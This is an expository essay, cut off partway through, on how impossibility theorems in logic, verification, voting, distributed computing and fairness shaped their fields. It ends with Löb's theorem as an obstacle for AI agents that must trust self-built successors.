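# Negative results and impossibility theorems in AI alignment, and their effect on research agendas

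## What a negative result can rule out

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental, but part is mathematical, and since about 2010 several of the mathematical lines of work have run into a negative result, a finding that some approach fails. The main cases concern agents that must trust their own successors, agents that people can shut down, machines that infer human values from human behaviour, debates between AI systems in front of a weaker judge, knowledge that a model has but does not report, and guarantees about language models. Each result may have ended the direction of research, ended one way of stating the problem, or had little to do with what the researchers did next. Deciding which happened requires working out what the result proves, because people often take such results to prove more than they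 do. It also requires checking the history, since a line of research can end for reasons unconnected with its theorems.

### The form of an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no X satisfies all of the conditions A1, A2, ..., An. In alignment, X is often a policy, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The conditions often concern the agent's utility or reward function, a numerical score over outcomes that theorists model the agent as maximising.

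A small example from arithmetic has the same structure. No whole number is even, prime and greater than 2, but a number can meet any two of these conditions: 4 is even and greater than 2, 3 is prime and greater than 2, and 2 is even and prime. A theorem about a list of conditions does not apply to anything that fails one of them, so dropping a condition always avoids the theorem, but it may not help. If "a perfect square" were added to the list, the theorem would still be true, but dropping that condition would gain nothing because the other three already conflict. Sometimes the condition that has to be dropped is the one that made the object worth having.

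An impossibility theorem can stop applying when one of its conditions is weakened, just as when one is dropped. The most common way to weaken a condition is to replace a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every possible input, with an average-case guarantee, which holds for most inputs drawn from some distribution. A single bad input is enough to refute a worst-case guarantee, even if that input never comes up in practice.

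Some negative results are counterexamples rather than theorems of this kind. A counterexample is a specific case in which a proposed method gives the wrong result, such as a file that crashes a photo viewer. It refutes the claim that the method always works, but the programmer can repair the method and try again. If every repair tried so far has failed on a new counterexample, people may reasonably suspect that no repair exists, but they have not proved it.

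A lower bound is a proof that a task takes at least some amount of a resource, such as time or memory. For example, ten names can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders. If someone sorts them by comparing two names at a time, each comparison can at best halve the number of remaining orders in the worst case. Since 21 halvings are too few, the job can take at least 22 comparisons. The task is still possible, and how much the bound matters depends on how many steps it requires. Some problems need only a few extra steps, while others need more than any computer could ever take. Lower bounds have conditions too. This one applies only to sorting by comparing names with each other, so it doesn't cover a clerk who drops each name into a pigeonhole by its first letter.

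Another kind of negative result reports that a problem is still open after researchers looked for a method and did not find one. This is evidence that no method exists, but only in proportion to how hard and how widely people searched. Readers sometimes misremember such a report as an impossibility proof.

### The halting problem and verified software

No program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops on that input or runs for ever. This theorem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, appears to forbid using software to check whether programs stop, which engineers now do regularly.

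Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program stops on a given input. We could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and runs H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If H answers that p stops, D loops forever. If H answers that p runs forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

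In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the impossibility of an infallible halting test to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose we had an infallible test for whether a program computes squares. Given a program *a* and an input *i*, we could write a new program that first runs *a* on *i* and then returns the square of whatever number the user entered. The new program computes squares exactly when *a* stops on *i*, so we could use the test to decide halting, which is impossible. The same method works for other properties, including whether a program meets its specification, the property software engineers care about most.

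It is tempting to conclude that nobody can prove software correct. Written out as a list, what Rice ruled out is a checking program that

- accepts every program in a general-purpose programming language,
- always finishes and gives an answer,
- is never wrong, and
- tests for a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour.

Working tools give up one or another of these requirements. Model checkers accept only systems with a finite number of states. Type checkers inspect a program's text and err only on the safe side, by rejecting some programs that would have run correctly. A proof search may never end. The theorem does not apply to a single program, because either "yes" or "no" is the right answer for that program, and a one-line program that prints the right word decides the case correctly. A proof would establish which word is right.

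The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system, the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification describes. They also proved that every call to the kernel terminates and returns control to the user's program, which answers the halting question for this one program.

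The team managed it partly by writing a kernel that would be easy to reason about. They built a prototype in a restricted part of the programming language Haskell and proved that all its functions terminate. They kept interrupts mostly off while the kernel runs, and they moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel, so that only the allocation mechanism needed a proof. The proof still took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and general groundwork. It runs to 200,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 found through early use of the kernel.

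Proofs about programs that run in parallel are much harder than proofs about sequential ones, and in 2009 Klein and colleagues also left machines with several processors for future work. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, reported progress in April on a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each processor core. This presumably avoids much of the difficulty, since the copies need not share one kernel's memory.

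For most other software the obstacle was cost, which has fallen steeply. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and the formal-methods firm Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many machine-generated inputs to see whether any crash it. The proofs cover the worst case, not just a sample of inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish for 239 test programs that no input under 64 MB leads to a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the proof code at 180 million lines,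 while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion.

The proofs limit input size and assume a fixed memory budget, so the programs they cover have only finitely many states, and Rice's theorem does not apply to them. In principle, one could run every input and watch for a crash or a repeated state, which would mean an endless loop. But there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, so dropping the condition "every program" removes the impossibility but leaves an infeasible amount of work. A proof avoids this work, when someone can find one. Claude did not find one for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those as well. In other cases Claude had to patch bugs first, so the program it proved safe differed slightly from the original.

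Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning for any of this. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects anything invalid and the model tries again. The model does the open-ended work of finding a proof, and the checker verifies it mechanically. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used the same division of labour at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. Their AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that a reader still has to trust.

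Verified software can still fail where its proof relies on unproven assumptions. In *The Proof*, Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warned that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The project's public list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, says that the proofs take for granted, among other things, that about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as advertised. The maintainers consider the list an advantage because sceptics can use it to see where to look. Keles, however, reports not feeling much confidence on hearing that someone has formally verified a system.

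The abstract specification of seL4 is a third the size of the code and simpler to think about. The comparison with alignment is limited because nobody has a similar specification of what it means for an AI system to do what people intend. Much of the dispute in alignment is therefore about which conditions to choose.

### Effects on an agenda, and how to establish them

A formulation is a problem plus the assumptions and success conditions under which people study it. An agenda is a sustained research programme by identifiable people towards one kind of solution. A negative result applies to a formulation, and its effect on an agenda can vary widely.

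A negative result can end work on a problem if every condition in the problem was essential to what people wanted. No serious computer scientist is looking for a universal halting test, for example. A negative result can also rule out only one formulation of a problem. Rice's theorem ruled out a checker that handles all programs, but people who wanted a correct kernel could still prove one correct. Researchers who keep working on a problem after such a result often look for assumptions of the theorem to relax. Tools that accept only finite systems or err only on the safe side fit this pattern.

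A negative result can also be a reason to change strategy. Builders of secure systems have long assumed that their code will contain bugs and tried to reduce the amount that runs with full privileges, though experience probably influenced that choice more than any theorem did. Finally, people can ignore the result, which is sensible only if its conditions do not describe their systems.

Researchers abandon an agenda when they stop working on it, whether or not anyone has refuted it. Showing that a negative result was the cause takes more than showing that it came first. The best evidence is a dated statement in which the researchers give the result as their reason, preferably from the time, since people simplify their motives in retrospect. Work should also have slowed after the result, not before it. Someone who leaves because of a theorem will usually move to a problem that the theorem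 does not cover, so a move to another problem with the same obstacle suggests a different motive. Finally, there should be no stronger rival cause, such as lost funding or a new technology that made the old question seem less urgent.

These tests can be applied to the early history of kernel verification. Two projects of the 1970s, UCLA Secure Unix and the Provably Secure Operating System, set out to do roughly what seL4 later did. Klein and colleagues recount that the UCLA team finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years, and that the other project never completed any substantial proof about its code. The undecidability that Rice's theorem establishes applied to their problem throughout, but it probably had almost nothing to do with why they fell short. The timing counts against it, because the theorem was already some 20 years old when they began, and so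 does the fact that later secure systems adopted the second project's design method. The UCLA team's own complaint was about labour, since one kind of reasoning, about conditions that every operation must preserve, had taken up most of the proof effort. Practical obstacles are also a strong rival explanation, since the proof software of the 1970s was rudimentary and the simplifications that the UCLA proofs required made the kernel about ten times slower.

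## Impossibility theorems in logic, voting, distributed computing and fairness, 1931 to the 2020s

Work on kernel verification continued despite an impossibility theorem, as did work in mathematical logic, voting theory, distributed computing and the study of fair prediction, where such theorems are central. Researchers in these four fields continued by giving up one of the conditions of their field's theorem. How much of the original goal they kept varied by field.

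### Logic: Gödel's theorems and Hilbert's programme

In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted to show that reasoning about infinite collections, which some mathematicians distrusted, could never lead to a contradiction. Hilbert's programme was to write all of mathematics as a formal system, a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and then to prove the system consistent, meaning that nobody can derive both a statement and its negation. The proof had to be finitary, using only reasoning about concrete strings of symbols, which even the sceptics accepted. In 1928 Hilbert announced that his younger colleagues Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had found such a proof for number theory.

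Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, apply to any formal system F that is consistent, has axioms a computer could recognise, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The first theorem is that F's language contains statements that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second, which Löb's theorem later generalised, is that F cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that arithmetic could express facts about proofs, and built a sentence G that is true exactly when the formal system F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because F can check any given proof by calculation. But that statement is equivalent to "not G", so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, which means G is true. (Showing that F also cannot disprove G takes a little more work.) F can reproduce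 this argument, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

Gödel's theorems apply to fewer systems than people often assume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete. A program can settle every statement in it, such as "every number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some y". The standard theory of the real numbers is complete even with multiplication. The theorems also concern only what a particular system can prove. Adding G to F as an axiom makes G provable, but the larger system then has an unprovable sentence of its own.

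Letters from the time show that Gödel's theorems changed Hilbert's programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* recounts that von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem in September 1930, derived the second independently and wrote to Gödel about it. Paul Bernays, Hilbert's assistant, wrote in January 1931 that a finitary consistency proof was impossible if every finitary argument could be written inside the system. He and Gödel both regarded that condition as unsettled. After about 1934, almost everyone accepted that the finitary methods known before Gödel could be written inside the system. According to *In the Shadow of Incompleteness*, von Neumann and Jacques Herbrand thought the theorems undermined the consistency programme, while Gödel and Bernays thought they left room for a fruitful theory of proofs.

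Gerhard Gentzen took up that second possibility in 1936 and proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, using a principle that the system itself cannot prove. This was transfinite induction up to an ordinal written ε₀, which means, roughly, that certain very long countdowns always end. In a simple countdown with two dials, each step either lowers the right-hand dial, or lowers the left-hand dial and resets the right-hand one to any number. Nobody can bound the number of steps in advance, but the countdown must stop because the left-hand dial can fall only finitely often. More elaborate countdowns need stronger versions of the principle, and ε₀ is the first level at which Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Gentzen assigned each formal derivation a position in such a countdown and showed that any derivation of a contradiction could be turned into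 another one lower down. A contradiction would therefore start a countdown that never ends, which the principle rules out.

Gentzen's proof did not achieve what Hilbert wanted, because a sceptic about arithmetic has to accept a principle that arithmetic cannot prove. Gentzen called the principle indisputable, but whether it counts as finitary is still debated. But the proof started a new field. Proof theorists now measure a theory's strength by the countdown needed to prove it consistent, and others work out which parts of mathematics reduce to finitary reasoning. Sieg (1998) reports in *Proof theory* that the bulk of classical analysis can be developed in theories that are conservative over arithmetic, meaning that they prove nothing about whole numbers that arithmetic could not already prove. A version of Hilbert's hope holds for much of the mathematics people use, although it failed for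 mathematics as a whole.

### Voting: Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which dates from 1950, concerns rules that turn the voters' individual rankings of some options into one ranking for the group. With three or more options, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- it accepts every possible combination of individual rankings;
- it always produces a consistent group ranking, without cycles;
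- if every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y;
- the group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y;
- no single voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the second condition, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Arrow proved that every other rule also breaks some condition. For instance, giving points for each place in a voter's ranking avoids cycles, but then the group's order of A and B can change when a voter moves only C in their ranking. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* presents this result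 alongside the impossibility theorem.

Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, accepts Arrow's theorem but rejects the common view that it shows no voting system can be fair, arguing that the theorem does not conflict with people's ordinary ideas of a fair election. Arrow's condition that only how voters order each pair of candidates may count is probably the easiest to doubt, since it prevents a voting rule from using information that most people would consider relevant.

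In 1948, before Arrow's theorem appeared, the economist Duncan Black had published a way to avoid the impossibility by dropping the requirement that the rule accept every combination of rankings. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Black called such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative in a majority vote, and no cycles arise. The three voters above cannot all have single-peaked preferences, because whichever option is in the middle of the line, one of them ranks it last, and a single-peaked voter never does that. Black's result helps when a single issue divides the voters, but it does not generally extend to disputes over several issues at once.

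Amartya Sen's work from 1970 onwards relaxed a condition hidden in the set-up, namely that the rule sees only rankings. Suppose the three voters score the options out of ten:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 11 |

The rankings are the same as before, but B now wins easily. But the total is meaningful only if a point is worth the same to each voter. If voter 3 cares three times as much as the scores indicate, and that voter's scores are tripled, C wins with 31. Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still applies to scores that can't be compared between people, so escaping it this way requires someone to make those comparisons. According to *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022), the theory of fair allocation obtained its positive results in a similar way, by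 letting the rule use more information.

Voters may also misreport their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a deterministic rule for picking a single winner must be a dictatorship if at least three options can win, voters may hold any ranking, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting. Suppose nine voters use a rule that elects whoever has the most first places. Four rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A, so A wins with four votes. If the last two pretend to prefer B, then B wins with five votes, which they like better than A winning.

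The usual way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to restrict preferences again, this time by introducing money. In 1961 William Vickrey described an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 5 and bid those amounts, the first gets it for 7. Bidding higher would not lower the price, and bidding below 7 would lose that bidder a painting they value at 10. No bidder can gain by misstating their value. The theorem does not apply because every bidder prefers to pay less and cares only about their own purchase, which rules out most of the conceivable rankings of outcomes.

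Mechanism design is the study of rules under which self-interested people produce a good outcome. Leonid Hurwicz started the field around 1960, and Gibbard's paper later contributed an early form of the revelation principle, one of its main tools. If a mechanism gives every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then some mechanism that asks people for their preferences and gives them no reason to lie produces the same results. Designers can therefore limit their search to truthful mechanisms. These mechanisms still depend on assumptions about preferences, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that standard truthful auctions fail when the bidders are language models whose valuations depend on the wording of the prompt. Theorists have also applied results of this kind to the training of language models.

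### Distributed computing: the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem

Computers that keep copies of the same data must agree on what to do next, for example whether to commit a payment. In the consensus problem, each computer starts with a value of 0 or 1, and all the working computers must eventually decide on the same value. Both outcomes must be possible, which rules out a protocol that always decides 0. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive and even one computer might crash.

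Other computers can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. Suppose three servers vote on a payment and the majority decides. Server A votes to commit, B votes to abort, and neither has heard from C. If they wait for C and it has crashed, they will wait forever. If they give up and abort, C may only have been slow, and may have already voted to commit, received A's vote, seen a majority of two and committed the payment.

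This example defeats two simple rules, but the proof covers every rule. A state is undecided if either outcome is still possible, depending on when messages arrive. At least one starting state is undecided. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, changing the starting values from all 0 to all 1, one computer at a time, would at some point change the outcome. The states just before and after that change would differ in only one computer's value. But if that computer crashed before doing anything, the others could not tell the two states apart and would decide the same way in both. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson then showed that, from any undecided state, messages can arrive in an order that delivers whichever message has waited longest and leaves the system undecided. If this repeats forever, a system that must tolerate a crash never reaches a decision, even though every message arrives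 and no computer crashes.

Researchers found ways around each of the conditions. Michael Ben-Or dropped determinism in 1983, the year the theorem first appeared at a conference. In his protocol, a computer that sees no clear majority flips a coin. The coins eventually agree with probability one, although this can take a long time with many computers. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer weakened the timing assumption in 1988. In their model of partial synchrony, messages have a maximum delay, but either its length is unknown or it holds only after some unknown time. Consensus is then possible if fewer than half the computers crash. Lynch had also helped prove the impossibility theorem, which suggests that she saw it as a reason to look for better assumptions.

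In the 1990s, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg asked how much information about crashes computers need to reach agreement. They gave each computer a failure detector, a component that lists the machines it suspects have crashed. If most machines keep working, they can reach agreement even when the detectors are wrong for a long time, as long as every crashed machine is eventually suspected permanently and some working machine eventually stops being suspected by anyone. Chandra and Toueg also proved, with Vassos Hadzilacos, that no weaker detector would be enough.

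Leslie Lamport's Paxos, which appeared in print in 1998 and became the basis of many production systems, gives up guaranteed termination. A computer that wants to propose a value picks a number and asks a majority of the machines to ignore proposals with lower numbers. The machines report any value they have already accepted, and the proposer must adopt the reported value with the highest proposal number. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so a value that a majority has accepted is always reported to later proposers, and two different values can never both win. As the theorem requires, the process can still run forever, because two proposers can keep blocking each other with higher numbers. In practice, engineers prevent this by choosing a leader and using timeouts, and the system makes progress whenever the network behaves reasonably well.

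Lamport recalls finding the Paxos algorithm while trying to prove that colleagues could not have built, as they claimed, a file system with similar guarantees. By this account, Paxos did not begin as an attempt to get around the theorem.

### Fairness: error rates and base rates

In May 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, they found that the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as white defendants (Green, 2021, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for either group. Both claims were correct, and theorems published soon afterwards explain how both can be true.

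Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used four quantities. The base rate p is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. They always satisfy

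FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or catches nobody. Take 1,000 people from each of two groups, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
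| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 50 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | about 0.067 |

People rated high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in the first group are three times as likely to be rated high-risk. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

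Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that estimate a probability, such as the risk of reoffending. Their first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it covers human judges as well as algorithms.

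Later researchers questioned whether anyone needs exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups and measured how much this eases the conflict between fairness measures. If accuracy replaces PPV, two groups with the same error rates differ in accuracy by the gap in base rates times the difference between FPR and FNR. With a tolerance of 5 points on each measure and base rates 20 points apart, about three quarters of all combinations of the two error rates are acceptable. Many of those combinations belong to useless predictors, but a more accurate tool also makes the tolerance easier to meet. Raising the PPV in the table from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the false positive rates to about 0.089 and 0.030, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 6. Small adjustments to the other two measures bring it under 5.

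Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that scores can nearly satisfy the three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The results are compatible because the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and 5 points is not close enough to zero.

Bell and colleagues then searched real data for lists of people that would satisfy all three constraints without losing precision. Their main results covered 16 combinations of task and group. They found such lists at every length they tried in eight combinations, at some lengths in six, and at none in two. One of those two was a Ukrainian language test with base rates of only 4% and 11%, so a small absolute gap between base rates does not guarantee that such a list exists. The search also used the true outcomes, so it shows that a fair selection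 exists, but not that a model could find it by predicting those outcomes, which is what an agency would need.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large the total violation has to be. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, they proved that

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × D,

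where each term on the left is a weighted sum and D is the difference between a group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of those without it. For two groups of equal size with the base rates in the table, D is about 0.27. A mean squared error of 0.15 gives a total of 0.04, and halving the error halves the total. If the right-hand side is not zero, the left-hand side cannot be zero either, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to the other, and one that reduces accuracy adds to the total. The terms have signs, though, so violations in opposite directions can cancel in the sum while still harming people. The identity also assumes a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin built an example with a numerical outcome in which an imperfect predictor meets both kinds of condition although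 the groups' averages differ.

Another line of work lets the base rates change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how they expect to be classified. Its mechanism first equalises error rates by adding randomness to the classification. It then adjusts the size of the reward or penalty for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. The impossibility theorems no longer apply once the base rates are equal. But two people with the same classification may face different penalties because they belong to different groups, and many people, and some courts, would call that unfair too.

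Green goes further, arguing that even a perfect risk tool, which would satisfy every condition in the theorems, would send more Black defendants to jail before trial, because past and present discrimination has left them with a higher measured risk. Green therefore objects to judging fairness only at the moment of decision. Reformers could reduce the social differences that produce unequal base rates, or reduce the harm that a bad rating does, for instance by detaining fewer people. These reforms don't contradict the theorems, which already made an exception for equal base rates. I find Green's diagnosis persuasive as an explanation of why the theorems seemed to matter so much, but a court deciding this week whom to release still faces the trade-off.

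Earlier theorems each dealt with a fixed combination of criteria, while *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility to every finite checklist of them. It also shows that if base rates differ, data stripped of all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, cannot help to predict the outcome. Among people with the same outcome, such data look alike in both groups, so each group's overall data are a mixture of the same two patterns, one for each outcome, in proportions set by its base rate. The overall data must also look alike in both groups, and different proportions can give the same mixture only if the patterns for the two outcomes are identical.

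### The selection problem

In each of these four histories, researchers gave up a condition and the field went on. Guo draws a general lesson of this kind in a thesis that cites Arrow, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, and Kleinberg and colleagues among its precedents, concluding that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule". These precedents show that a field can recover from an impossibility theorem, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because they all come from fields that survived. People write textbooks and encyclopedia entries about living fields, and those books describe how the field got past its theorem. If a theorem had persuaded everyone to leave a field, fewer people would remember it, whether or not they were right to go.

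Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for most measurements, and some physicists hoped that particles have additional properties, called hidden variables, that determine each result. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule this out. It assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when nobody can measure both together. This holds for quantum averages but cannot hold for individual values. In suitable units, a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular directions is always +1 or −1, but measuring the quantity that represents their sum always gives √2 or −√2, which no sum of two such values can equal.

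The philosopher Grete Hermann objected to this assumption in 1935, but few people noticed. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, and John Bell explained in 1966 why von Neumann's proof did not exclude it. Mermin sides with Hermann and Bell in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (1993) and, with Rüdiger Schack, in *Homer nodded* (2018). In their view, von Neumann failed to point out that a hidden-variable theory can violate the assumption and still agree with the rest of quantum mechanics. Jeffrey Bub, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), and Dennis Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), think the critics misread him. They think he claimed only that a hidden-variable theory would need a structure quite unlike that of quantum mechanics, which is true of Bohm's. If they are right, the theorem was sound and its readers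 drew too broad a conclusion from it. Either way, physicists cited it for decades against a kind of theory that it did not exclude.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on a simple kind of perceptron, an early neural network. A single unit that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The threshold cannot be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are off, and each input's weight must exceed the threshold, because the unit must fire when either input is on alone. The two weights together then exceed the threshold as well, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. For larger inputs, they proved that a perceptron cannot compute whether an odd number of inputs is on unless at least one of its intermediate units is connected to every input. Specialists already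 knew that networks with more layers could compute such functions, but nobody had a good way to train them.

The decline of neural network research in the 1970s is often blamed on Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Minsky and Papert said the work had stalled because nobody had found a better learning rule than the original one. But they had encouraged a broader reading of their proofs by writing in 1971 that they believed networks with a further layer could do little more than simple perceptrons. Bernard Widrow, who was working on neural networks at the time, thought the proofs mostly irrelevant. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the proofs came to count as a refutation of the whole approach because the rival symbolic school of AI was gaining money and authority. In his view, they served mainly to justify a decision that had other causes. By the late 1980s backpropagation,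 a method for training multilayer networks, had revived the field, from which today's language models descend.

Even these two cases are known only because someone eventually revived the abandoned idea. If a misread theorem ended a line of work for good, no later researchers in that line would point out the mistake, so nobody can count such cases.

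## Löb's theorem and agents that trust their successors, 2013 to 2026

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which defeated Hilbert's original plan, also led to the first formal obstacle that shaped an alignment agenda. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wanted to know when an AI system that could rewrite its own code or build a more capable replacement would keep its goals and safeguards. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled the problem with "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

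An agent cannot decide whether to approve a smarter successor by predicting everything the successor will do. If it could predict all of that, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out, the successor would not be smarter. The agent has to rely on general facts about the successor, such as the rule it uses to choose actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

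### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent runs a reactor, and its goal is that the reactor never overheats. It takes an action only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe, meaning that the reactor will not overheat if the agent takes it. One available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. To approve this, the parent would need to reason as follows:

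1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Whatever the successor does will therefore be safe, so building it is safe.

The parent can prove the first step by examining the successor's code. It must prove the second step in T, even though that step looks harmless because the parent already relies on T.

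Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. Suppose the parent, reasoning in T, could prove for every action that if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including draining the coolant. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove the statement.

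Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add "not P" to T as an axiom. The larger system proves that P is false, so it also proves that T does not prove P. If T does not prove P, then adding "not P" to T causes no contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. The larger system is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

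### Escapes that kept formal proof

The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker formal system. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T0, but that successor cannot approve another agent that uses T0. Designers could repeat the step a hundred times to build T100 and give the first agent that system. The hundredth successor would still be unable to approve an equal, and each successor could prove less than its predecessor, which is a poor fit for agents that are supposed to improve themselves.

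An endless chain of theories, each proving the next one sound, has a different flaw. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that no theory in such a chain is true of the ordinary whole numbers. In 2013 Yudkowsky illustrated how an agent can then trust its successors too much, using an agent that must press a button on some day, no matter which. On the first day, the agent knows that its successor will act only on a proof that someone presses the button. It trusts that proof and leaves the job to the successor, which reasons the same way. Nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will.

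Fallenstein's proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same system. T contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number, and for every statement φ about κ it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

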